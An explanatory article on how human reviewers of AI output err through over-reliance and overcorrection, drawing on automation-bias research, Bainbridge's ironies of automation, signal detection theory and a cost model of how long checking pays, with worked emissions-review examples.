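# Over-reliance and over-correction when people review AI output

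## What a reviewer of AI output can get wrong

A reviewer of AI output accepts, corrects or rejects what an AI system produces before anyone uses it. Translators, programmers, doctors, teachers and people who label data for machine learning all do some of this work. A reviewer can accept a wrong output (undercorrection) or mark or change a correct one as if it were wrong (overcorrection).

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment based on the task of gathering greenhouse gas figures from company reports. One table gives a company's emissions for 2019 and 2020, divided into direct emissions (Scope 1), emissions from purchased electricity (Scope 2) and other indirect emissions along the value chain (Scope 3). A line above the table gives the 2020 Scope 3 emissions as 533, "according to the AI", and the reviewer must say whether this is correct. The figure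 is correct, because the Scope 3 row shows 533 tonnes under 2020. An AI that had read the neighbouring column would have given 869, the figure for 2019. In other tables, the researchers planted a value from the wrong scope, a misspelled or invented number, or a figure that broke one of the rules at the foot of the screen, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company.

The analyst can accept the AI's figure without checking it, or she can check it against the table first, then accept it if it matches and correct it if it doesn't. She can also ignore the suggestion and read the number off the table herself, which discards the AI's work whether it was good or bad. Accepting a figure is recorded as the same click whether or not she checked it, so it is hard to supervise review from the log alone.

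### The two errors and their rates

An output is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or flags it as wrong. A reviewer who flags an output may or may not supply a replacement.

| | Output is correct | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | Right decision | Undercorrection |
| **Reviewer flags** | Overcorrection | Right decision (a catch) |

Each error has its own rate with its own denominator, and Beck and colleagues define them in the same way:

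- Undercorrection rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- Overcorrection rate = correct outputs flagged ÷ all correct outputs

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, so it equals one minus the undercorrection rate. The false-flag rate is another name for the overcorrection rate.

Suppose that an AI has extracted 1,000 figures, of which 100 are wrong, and that two reviewers each go through the whole batch.

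| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures caught, of 100 | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong figures accepted | 80 | 10 |
| Correct figures flagged, of 900 | 10 | 80 |
| Catch rate | 20% | 90% |
| False-flag rate | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 91% |

Both reviewers made 90 mistakes and scored 91%. Reviewer A let 80 wrong figures into the finished dataset, while Reviewer B let in 10 and spent time on 80 figures that were already correct. A third person who clicked "correct" a thousand times without looking would score 90%.

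The tie also depends on the share of figures that are wrong. If half of the 1,000 figures were wrong and both reviewers kept their rates, A's accuracy would fall to about 59% while B's would stay at about 91%. An accuracy score therefore reflects both the reviewer and the batch. Measuring how well someone tells wrong outputs from correct ones, separately from how readily they flag, requires both rates.

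Which of the two reviewers an employer should prefer depends on how much harm each mistake does. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes an ASHA, a community health worker in India, who consults a chatbot. If she rejects a correct answer, she falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, and at worst the chatbot has added nothing. If she acts on an incorrect answer, she may give the wrong dose. This reasoning is sound when a good fallback exists, but weaker when the reviewer's own replacement may be worse than the AI's output, or when time spent on false alarms leaves less time for catching real errors.

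Published rates need careful reading because researchers do not all count the same events. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with help from AI systems, counts over-reliance only when people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. This happened in 1.7% of the cases where the humans were initially right, while the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from AI help. An analyst who accepts a wrong emissions figure without having formed a view has undercorrected, but the 1.7% would not include her.

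*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the literature from 2018 to 2025 and identifies 22 experiments that used objective metrics to measure whether people relied on AI at the right times. Twenty of them used a sequential design, in which participants typically decide alone before they see the AI's advice, and twenty recruited novices. A reviewer at work usually sees the AI's answer first and often knows the field, so these findings apply less directly to review.

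### Three things that people call over-correction

In ordinary speech, "over-correction" covers several events that do different amounts of harm. The overcorrection rate measures only one of them, flagging a correct output. For example, the analyst may mark the correct value 533 as wrong, perhaps because she misread a column heading. If the form then requires a replacement, she may look again and type 533, leaving the dataset no worse and losing half a minute.

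Changing a right answer to a wrong one is more serious. When she types 869, she puts an error in the dataset that the AI did not make. Measuring this requires comparing the final value with the true one, because a count of flags does not show it. The same comparison also detects failed corrections when the AI is wrong. A reviewer can flag a wrong figure and get credit for a catch, but then replace it with another wrong figure.

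Over-editing means changing more of an output than its faults require, whether or not the result is worse. It happens mostly with text and code, where a reviewer can fix one sentence or rewrite the page, and rarely with a single number. It is the hardest of these events to measure because someone must first decide what the faults required. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes teaching assistants in a large undergraduate course who could accept, edit or dismiss AI drafts of comments on student writing. One assistant adopted a draft and added the question "What kind of substitutes are they?" Another added a hint that the student had mentioned deadweight loss, an economics term, without really explaining it. The drafts were accurate but sometimes too generic to help a student who had nearly got the point, because the designers had constrained the system to stay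 close to the marking scheme and not reveal answers. A measure that treated every change to an accurate draft as over-editing would count these additions against the assistants.

### Trust and reliance

The common explanation that people undercorrect because they trust AI too much confuses an attitude with an action. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the action that may follow. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and people act on that intention only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than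 it saves.

People can also rely on an AI they don't trust. An analyst who thinks poorly of the AI but has 400 tables to finish by the evening may accept most of its figures. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk as motives for relying on a system, apart from any trust in it. This analyst would score as sceptical on a trust questionnaire, even though her undercorrection rate would resemble that of someone who trusts the AI too much.

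Over-reliance, then, is a behavior. In *Overreliance on AI*, a review of about 60 papers for Microsoft, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022) say that it occurs when users start accepting incorrect AI outputs. In review work, it can be measured as undercorrection. A high acceptance rate is not evidence of over-reliance, because if 900 of 1,000 figures are correct, a perfect reviewer accepts 900. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about studies that report only how often people agree with an AI. From agreement alone, we can't tell whether a person was right to agree or would have reached the same answer without the AI.

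### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of searching for information oneself. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s, and an early use is in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automation Bias*, their study of pilots who flew scenarios in cockpits with computer displays, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not report it. This would happen if an AI summary of the company's report left out a footnote that excludes a subsidiary, and the analyst didn't notice the footnote was missing. An error of commission is following the aid's instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence, such as accepting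 869 for the 2020 emissions.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured how often people missed events an automated aid didn't announce and how often they followed its wrong recommendations. Eighty students did a simulated flight task, in which they kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map and responding to 100 events. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for those without it. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average, and only one student never did.

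These students followed the aid even though they underrated it, putting its reliability at about 82% when it was right 94% of the time, so "too much trust" describes their behavior poorly. They averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.68 without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the missed events as cause for alarm about cockpit design. The overall scores suggest a narrower worry, that a helpful aid can leave people worse prepared for the few occasions when it fails.

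Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use an algorithm's judgement when one would accept the same judgement from a person. Dietvorst and colleagues established the term in 2015, with evidence that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans overall. Later results are mixed, with some experiments finding a preference for algorithmic advice. Aversion is only one possible cause of overcorrection, since an analyst with no feelings about AI can wrongly flag 533 because she misread the table. It is also not simply the reverse of automation bias. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* attributes the rejection of correct answers largely to the health worker's relationship with her own expertise, so a measure aimed at one error may do nothing about the other.

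### Bainbridge's argument about monitoring

Engineers met both problems in industrial plants well before anyone reviewed the output of a language model. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the rest. Much of the rest is monitoring, which people are bad at. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

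Bainbridge's deeper objection applies even to an attentive operator. The plant's owner installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Where the computer works faster and takes more factors into account than a person can, the operator cannot retrace its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the owner brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no good basis for making that judgement either. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". It also gets harder with time, because operators lose skills they no longer practise. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

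Her paper also describes the opposite failure. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. In a study she cites, performance was worse with computer aid because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

The limits on sustained attention apply less directly to the analyst than to a control-room operator, because she must respond to every figure in her table rather than wait for a rare alarm, and she can take as long as her employer allows. But she still fully faces the problem of checking a system that may be better at the task than she is.

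### Why review has become common work

People in offices, clinics and classrooms increasingly check drafts, code and decisions that they did not produce, which puts them in the position Bainbridge described in control rooms. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality research agency, describes clinicians shifting from decision-makers to AI reviewers. Doctors and nurses who once wrote patient messages or made diagnoses from scratch now decide whether to accept, reject or revise what a system proposes. Policymakers add to the demand for reviewers by calling for human oversight, which, as Passi and Vorvoreanu observe, makes users the last line of defence against AI failures. In data work, errors that reviewers miss spread beyond a single document because developers train later models on the approved labels.

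Saving time is a clear reason to have people review AI output instead of doing the work by hand. *Closing Cost-Quality Gap in Document VLMs* (2026) reports on 50 trained annotators who processed documents with AI suggestions, over three months and several million entries. Confirming a suggested value took about 0.3 times as long as entering one by hand, and correcting one took about 1.1 times as long. At those rates, review is faster than manual entry if annotators confirm more than one value in eight, and it takes 38% of the manual time if they confirm nine in ten. The manual times came from fields for which the system had offered no suggestion, and these may have been harder than the rest, which would exaggerate the time saved. The 0.3 figure also includes any confirmations that annotators gave without reading, so some of the time saved may come from skipped checks.

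## Why more or less trust trades one error for the other

The analyst checking an AI's emissions figures often cannot tell at a glance whether a figure is wrong. A number that appears nowhere in the table looks suspicious at once, but one wrongly taken from the neighbouring column looks plausible, and a correct one can look odd because the company's emissions halved in a year. She has to decide how much doubt is enough to flag a figure.

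Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe mathematically how people decide whether a faint signal is present in background noise. When people review AI output, the signal is an error.

### Evidence and the criterion

Suppose each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of error, measured on a single scale. Correct outputs vary around a low average and wrong outputs around a higher one. In the simplest version of the theory, both groups form bell-shaped (normal) curves with the same spread. The reviewer flags every output whose evidence exceeds a certain point, the criterion. Because the curves overlap, she will accept some wrong outputs and flag some correct ones wherever she sets the criterion.

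Two numbers describe her performance. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) expresses in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, she flags correct outputs as often as wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the position of her flagging point relative to the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means that she demands more evidence than the midpoint and so flags less. Both numbers follow from the catch rate and the false-flag rate:

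- d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-flag rate)
- c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-flag rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the average. Half of the curve lies below its average, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the average, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

Suppose a reviewer flags 70% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones. Since z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.20) is −0.842, her d′ is 0.524 + 0.842, or about 1.37. Her c is −½ (0.524 − 0.842), or about 0.16, so she is slightly reluctant to flag.

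The same formulas show how the two reviewers who tied at 91% accuracy on 1,000 emissions figures differ. Reviewer A caught 20% of the wrong figures and flagged 1.1% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.45 and a c of about 1.56. Reviewer B caught 90% and flagged 8.9%, which gives a d′ of about 2.63 and a c close to zero. A is worse at telling wrong figures from correct ones and also far more reluctant to flag. If a manager told A to be more suspicious, A could match B's 90% catch rate only by flagging about 390 of the 900 correct figures, compared with B's 80, because A's d′ would still be 1.45.

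### More trust, less trust and better detection

Trust is an attitude, but it can affect the behavior that c describes. Suppose the reviewer hears that the AI has improved but learns nothing about which outputs are still wrong. If she acts on the news, she will demand more evidence before flagging an output, which raises c and leaves d′ unchanged. The table shows the results when the reviewer with a d′ of 1.37 checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

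| | d′ | c | Wrong outputs accepted, of 100 | Correct outputs flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.37 | 0.16 | 30 | 180 |
| More trust (c up by 0.5) | 1.37 | 0.66 | 49 | 81 |
| Less trust (c down by 0.5) | 1.37 | −0.34 | 15 | 330 |
| Better detection (d′ up by 1) | 2.37 | 0.16 | 15 | 81 |

Reviewers who trust the AI more raise 99 fewer false flags but miss 19 more errors. Trusting it less halves the number of missed errors but adds 150 false flags. Only better detection reduces both, with as few missed errors as under low trust and as few false flags as under high trust.

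More trust also raises her overall accuracy from 79% to 87%, even though more of the AI's errors remain in the finished work.

In practice, a change in trust may do worse than trade one error for the other. A reviewer who trusts the AI more may also spend less time checking its output, which leaves her with less evidence and lowers her d′, her ability to tell correct output from incorrect output.

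Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against this bias may lead people to discount AI output too heavily, which would make the system less useful. Because the article singles out automation bias, providers may have an incentive to design systems that encourage overcorrection. The paper concedes that this could suit the law's purpose, since oversight exists to reduce the risks that AI creates. In the table's terms, a general warning about automation bias tries to lower c. Whether that helps depends on where c was before and how much harm each error does.

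### Where the criterion should be

A reviewer can calculate the best criterion if she knows how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses this standard result to model how people and automated systems tell targets from noise.

Let q be the share of outputs that are wrong. Before she looks at an output, the odds that it is wrong are q to (1 − q). The evidence multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be from a wrong output than from a correct one. She should flag when the expected harm of accepting exceeds the expected harm of flagging, and this happens when

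likelihood ratio > ((1 − q) / q) × (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss)

Under the equal-spread assumption, the best c is the natural logarithm of the right-hand side divided by d′.

Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false flag. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the threshold is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, so the reviewer should flag even when the evidence slightly favours the output being correct. If the developer improves the system until only 1% are wrong, the threshold rises to 99 × 0.1 = 9.9. The next table gives the results for the reviewer with a d′ of 1.37 if she places her criterion perfectly in both cases.

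| Per 1,000 outputs | 10% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best c | −0.08 | 1.68 |
| Catch rate | 78% | 16% |
| False-flag rate | 27% | 0.9% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 22 | 8 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 245 | 9 |

The reviewer's catch rate falls from 78% to 16% with the better system, but she is as good as before at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, and fewer errors reach the finished work. An auditor who saw only the catch rate might conclude that she had become complacent. If she had kept her old criterion on the better system, she would have caught about six more errors but raised about 260 more false flags. If one miss is as bad as ten false flags, catching those six errors would justify only about 60 more false flags.

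This reasoning justifies a falling catch rate only if a miss is moderately worse than a false flag. If a miss were 110 times as bad, the best criterion at a 1% error rate would be the one she used at 10%, and letting her catch rate fall would be a mistake. The calculation also assumes that she knows the error rate q, but many reviewers learn it only from the errors they notice. The rarity of errors can also affect how well people search, separately from where they set their criterion.

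The effort of flagging a figure depends partly on how the review is set up. Flagging takes more work when the reviewer has to type a replacement for every figure she rejects, so the correction requirement in Beck and colleagues' experiment may have shifted reviewers' criterion for flagging.

### Oversight as detecting errors and then intervening

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, brought signal detection theory into the debate about what human oversight of AI should achieve. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if people reliably detect errors, and they define effective oversight as reliable detection followed by effective intervention. They call the reviewer's readiness to report an error "response bias", which corresponds to c.

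Their account covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. An emissions figure can be checked against the company's report, but someone has to choose a standard for what makes a hiring recommendation unfair. Without that standard, the catch rate can't be calculated. Two overseers who use different standards can each look insensitive when judged by the other's standard, even if both apply their own perfectly.

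Langer and colleagues group the influences on detection into features of the task, the system and the person, and say that all three may affect both sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c). In emissions review, a link from the AI's figure to the page of the report it came from gives the analyst better evidence, which should raise d′. Knowing how companies report emissions should also raise it. A rule that every flag goes to a supervisor for approval should raise c, because it gives her a reason to flag fewer figures but no evidence about any of them. A tight deadline could affect both, because it leaves her less time to gather evidence and makes the time each flag takes harder to spare.

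*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) suggests that features of the system and of the person can affect different numbers. In its experiment, 290 people looked at sets of 16 words, which included misleading clues, and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone. Others received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A final group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

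Participants who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present. Their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than for people working alone, depending on the design. The group without recommendations differed from people working alone by 0.09, which could have been chance. Benk and Miller found no significant effect of the designs on d′ or overall accuracy. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge did not predict their c, so expertise did not protect them from the shift.

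The signal in this experiment was a theme in the words, not an error by the AI, so the lower c does not mean that people accepted more wrong advice. Each participant judged only 20 puzzles, too few to rule out a modest effect on d′. The experiment supports the narrower point that an interface can change which mistakes people make while their accuracy stays about the same.

Detecting an error is of little use to someone who cannot act on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an overseer needs: knowledge of the situation, the power to change the outcome, self-control and the right intentions. Signal detection theory describes part of the first. A member of an admissions committee may have a high d′ and spot every bad recommendation from an AI tool, but that doesn't protect applicants if the university ignores her objections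 by default.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places error detection between a less demanding and a more demanding goal of oversight. The less demanding goal is for a person to take over when the system fails. The more demanding one is for the person and AI together to do better than either alone, which requires the person to correct bad outputs and leave good ones unchanged. Someone who flagged every output would detect every error but not meet the more demanding goal.

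### Whether to aim at detection or at trust

Researchers who study appropriate reliance want people to trust AI when it is right, rather than more or less across the board. They therefore have good grounds to object to the argument that, because raising or lowering trust trades one error for the other, designers should leave trust alone and help people detect errors instead.

Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. A reviewer who cannot verify everything must take some outputs on trust, so a designer who ignores trust overlooks part of how reviewers decide. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues ask decision-makers to rely on correct advice and reject incorrect advice. As quoted by Raees and Papangelis, they define appropriate reliance as the "ability to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice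 and to act upon that discrimination". Schemmer et al. describe this as reliance "on a case-by-case basis" and measure both how often people follow the AI when it is right and how often they keep their own judgement when it is wrong.

These two measures contain the same information as the two review rates. Following correct advice means avoiding a false flag, and overriding wrong advice is a catch, although reliance studies usually count only cases in which the person first held a different view. Someone who scores well on both measures has a high d′. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject a crude contrast between detection and trust, but a reviewer still needs a way to tell which cases deserve her trust.

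A reviewer needs information that separates right outputs from wrong ones. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) formalizes this for a person who works with an alarm. The best strategy is to use a lenient criterion for declaring a signal when the alarm sounds and a stricter one when it does not.

The same idea works when the AI labels its own outputs. Suppose it marks 200 of 1,000 figures as "low confidence", and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. The error rate is then 30% among the marked figures and 5% among the rest. The reviewer with a d′ of 1.37, for whom a miss is still as bad as ten false flags, should be very ready to flag a marked figure and fairly reluctant to flag the others. If she is, she misses 19 errors instead of 22 and flags 185 correct figures instead of 245. Over the whole batch, her d′ rises from 1.37 to about 1.70.

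Now suppose the labels are random and she believes them. Then 34 errors escape and she flags about 206 correct figures. She still adjusts her trust case by case, following the labels as closely as before, but she again trades one error for the other. The gain in the first version came from the information in the labels, and it depended on that information adding to what she could see for herself. If the AI is most confident about the errors that people find hardest to spot, the benefit shrinks.

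Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found a way to measure how much loss each problem causes. They point out that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can produce contradictory diagnoses. If a person does better with AI help than without it, but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to under-rely on it. Yet counting the mistakes in the same study may show that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance. Low sensitivity would explain both, because someone who cannot tell good advice from bad makes both errors.

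Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the AI, and they compare four scores. Suppose always following the better of the AI and the person would earn 70 points, and an ideal decision-maker who chose between them case by case would earn 90. If that decision-maker had to side with the AI exactly as often as the real person did, the score would be 88. The real person earned 75. Of the 20 points available from combining the two, the person lost 2 by siding with the AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss, 10%) and 13 by siding with it on the wrong cases (discrimination loss, 65%).

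Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school entrance test with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people sided with the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which came from siding with the AI on the wrong questions. Their main calculation probably exaggerates this loss because it assumes the ideal decision-maker has hindsight, but they report that a more cautious calculation led to the same conclusions.

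A larger analysis gives a similar result. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions in all, in which people received AI advice on skin cancer, fake videos, hotel reviews and other matters. When the AI disagreed with their first judgement, people mostly kept their original answer. They rejected 80% of the wrong advice and 66% of the right advice, which implies a d′ of only about 0.43.

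The same data show that a badly placed criterion can itself lower accuracy. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, so people would have been right that often if they had always deferred to it. They were actually right in about 52%. More trust would have made them more accurate even if they got no better at telling good advice from bad. But always deferring would also have meant accepting every piece of wrong advice, and on these figures it does more harm than good once a miss is more than about a third worse than a false flag.

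Individual datasets show when it is enough to change how readily people take advice. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Berger and colleagues found that taking more advice would by itself have helped a great deal. When the task was to judge whether book reviews were positive, people scored 88% and the AI 84%, and people's readiness to take advice was already close to neutral. A large gain there would have required people to get much better at telling good advice from bad.

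An employer should therefore find out whether the problem is reviewers' sensitivity or their criterion before choosing a remedy. Attempts to improve appropriate reliance have had mixed results. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported a positive effect of their intervention, five a negative effect and six no explicit effect. Some of the failed interventions may have shifted people's criterion when the problem was their sensitivity, but most of these studies did not separate the two.

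The separation is not always clean in practice. In their reanalysis of the hotel review experiment, Guo and colleagues found that telling people how accurate the AI was reduced discrimination loss more than highlighting the words behind its predictions did. The overall accuracy figure gave no information about any particular review, but perhaps it helped people decide when their own hunch was strong enough to outweigh the AI's advice, rather than only changing how often they sided with the AI. If so, general information about a system can improve decisions about individual cases, provided people have some sense of when they are right.

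### What the model leaves out

A single scale of evidence treats all errors as alike. Suppose half of the wrong emissions figures are invented and half come from the wrong year, and the analyst catches 95% of the invented ones and 45% of the others. Her overall catch rate is 70%. If the developer stops the AI from inventing numbers, her overall rate falls to 45%, although she is reviewing exactly as before. An employer who wants to improve her d′ has to know which kinds of error she misses.

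The model also allows only two responses, flagging an output or not flagging it, so it cannot represent over-editing. Lee and See note that reliance is often a matter of degree. A reviewer of text or code can accept a draft, change a word, rewrite a paragraph or ask a colleague.

Flagging an output also doesn't guarantee that it ends up correct. The reviewer in the earlier example catches 70 of 100 errors and flags 180 correct outputs. If she fixes 80% of the errors she catches, 14 are still wrong. If she replaces 5% of the correct outputs she flagged with wrong ones, she adds 9 more. The finished work then contains 53 errors, including the 30 she missed, and d′ and c do not account for the other 23.

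Finally, the model takes the reviewer's evidence as given. In practice, the analyst chooses whether to glance at the figure, find the right row or open the full report, and her d′ depends on that choice. Checking more closely takes time, so she also has to decide when another minute of it is worthwhile.

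## How the cost of checking leads to acceptance or rewriting

Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while its likely benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes. If checking stops being worthwhile very early, the reviewer can either accept the output as it stands or set it aside and do the work herself.

### How long it pays to check

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search for an error that may or may not be there. Lijo, an independent researcher, measures every cost in minutes of work and uses five quantities:

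- q is the probability that the draft is wrong.
- V is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking it.
- κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error if there is one.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error she has found.
- C is the number of minutes an error costs someone later if it escapes.

If the draft contains an error, a reviewer who checks for V minutes will find it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). When κ is 5 minutes, the chance is 63% after 5 minutes, 86% after 10 and 95% after 15. The formula assumes the reviewer searches steadily without knowing where the error is. It comes from search theory, and Lijo credits it to B. O. Koopman, who set it out in a 1946 report for the US Navy.

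Accepting the draft unread has an expected cost of qC. Checking it for V minutes has an expected cost of

V + q(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + q e^(−V/κ) C

The first term is the time spent checking, the second is the repair of errors she finds, and the third is the harm from errors she misses. She should continue for as long as the next minute saves more than a minute. The chance that it turns up an error is about q e^(−V/κ)/κ, and finding one saves C − R, because she pays for the repair instead of the consequences. The best stopping point is where the two multiplied together equal one, which gives

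V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(C − R)

When the error rate q is below the threshold q†, checking isn't worthwhile and the best V is zero. Checking one draft is the simplest case of a problem Koopman solved in 1957, how to divide a search among many places. His answer was to search only where the target is likely enough to be, and to leave every searched place with the same remaining chance of a miss.

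With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and C at 600, q† is about 0.85%. A reviewer who follows the rule lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 2%. She catches 92% of the errors in the first case and 58% in the second, because she then spends less time looking. A more accurate AI therefore saves her time but doesn't reduce the errors in the finished work until its error rate falls below 0.85%, when she stops checking. Making errors easier to find lowers κ and therefore q†, so fewer errors get through.

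These results depend on the strong assumptions that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that every repair succeeds, and that the reviewer decides in advance how long to look. Lijo found that the constant escape rate is only approximate if the reviewer stops at the first error, and that it fails if the chance of finding an error follows a differently shaped curve. The reviewer also has to know q. To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to audit about 350 drafts and find all of them clean.

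The reviewer in the model also never mistakes a correct figure for a wrong one. The model can explain why people accept wrong output, but we would have to add another option to explain why they discard good output.

### Accepting, checking or rewriting

Lijo's reviewer chooses only between accepting and checking. A person who reviews text, code or analysis can also throw the draft away and write her own. Comparing this option with the other two requires H, the minutes it takes to do the work by hand, and w, the probability that her own version contains an error. The expected cost of rewriting is then H + wC. The formula doesn't include q or κ because she no longer needs to find out whether the AI was right.

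Suppose an analyst has to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, which takes 90 minutes by hand. The AI's draft is wrong 10% of the time, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and the analyst's own briefs are wrong 0.5% of the time. The table gives the expected loss from each choice in minutes.

| | κ = 5, C = 600 | κ = 60, C = 600 | κ = 60, C = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unread | 60 | **60** | 120 |
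| Check for the best length of time | **18** | No checking pays | 102 |
| Rewrite | 93 | 93 | **96** |
| Best checking time | 12 | 0 | 41 |
| Share of errors found by checking | 92% | 0% | 50% |

In the first case, an error takes five minutes to find on average, perhaps because the AI has given a page number for every figure. The analyst checks for 12 minutes, and the total, including repairs and the few errors that escape, comes to about 18 minutes.

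In the second case, the draft has no page numbers and an error takes an hour to find. Her first minute of checking has about a 1 in 600 chance of finding an error and would save 590 minutes if it did, so on average it saves slightly less than the minute she spends. Later minutes save even less. She does best to accept the draft unread, although the AI is as accurate as in the first case.

In the third case, an uncaught error does twice as much harm. The total for accepting the output is now 120 minutes. The total for checking it is 102 minutes, because 41 minutes of checking find only half of the errors. Rewriting has the lowest total, at 96 minutes.

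The analyst believed the same thing about the AI in the second and third cases, and in each she chose the least burdensome option. To an auditor who counted only errors, she would seem to have trusted the AI too much in the second case, where the undercorrection rate was 100%, and too little in the third, where she replaced nine correct drafts for every wrong one.

As checking takes longer, it stops being the best option, and the choice between accepting and rewriting every draft then depends on the loss from an escaped error (C). When a check takes 5 minutes (κ = 5), checking is best for any C above 60 minutes. When it takes 60 minutes, checking is best only while C is between 610 and about 1,075 minutes (leaving aside losses of many hundreds of hours), and in that range it never saves more than 7 minutes over the next best option. Once κ passes about 94 minutes, slightly more than it takes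 to write the brief by hand, the analyst should accept every draft if C is below about 950 minutes and rewrite every draft if C is higher. Checking becomes worthwhile again only if C exceeds a thousand hours, and she should then check her own brief as well.

When errors are hard to find, a small mistake about the AI's reliability can also make her switch from accepting its output to rewriting it. In the second case, suppose she believes that the AI is wrong 20% of the time, when the true rate is still 10%. She expects to lose 120 minutes by accepting, 103 by checking and 93 by rewriting, so she rewrites and loses 33 minutes more than if she had accepted. In the first case, the same mistake makes her check for three or four minutes longer, but she catches a few more errors, so she loses about one minute overall.

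OpenAI's GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, gives some idea of how long checking takes. According to Lijo, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task in its main subset and 109 minutes to review an output, if the time they spent grading is a fair stand-in for review. Even if the AI produced drafts instantly, reviewing every output would then limit the workflow to about 3.7 times the speed of doing the work by hand.

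### When someone else pays for the error

The calculations so far count every minute equally, no matter who loses it. In practice, the reviewer spends her own time checking, while the consequences of a missed error often fall on a client, a colleague or a later user of the data.

Suppose the analyst in the first case bears only a tenth of the harm, because most of the 600 minutes fall on another department. For her, C is 60 and the threshold q† rises to 10%, which equals the AI's error rate, so she has no reason to check. Her employer then loses an average of 60 minutes per brief instead of 18, but most of that loss doesn't appear on her timesheet.

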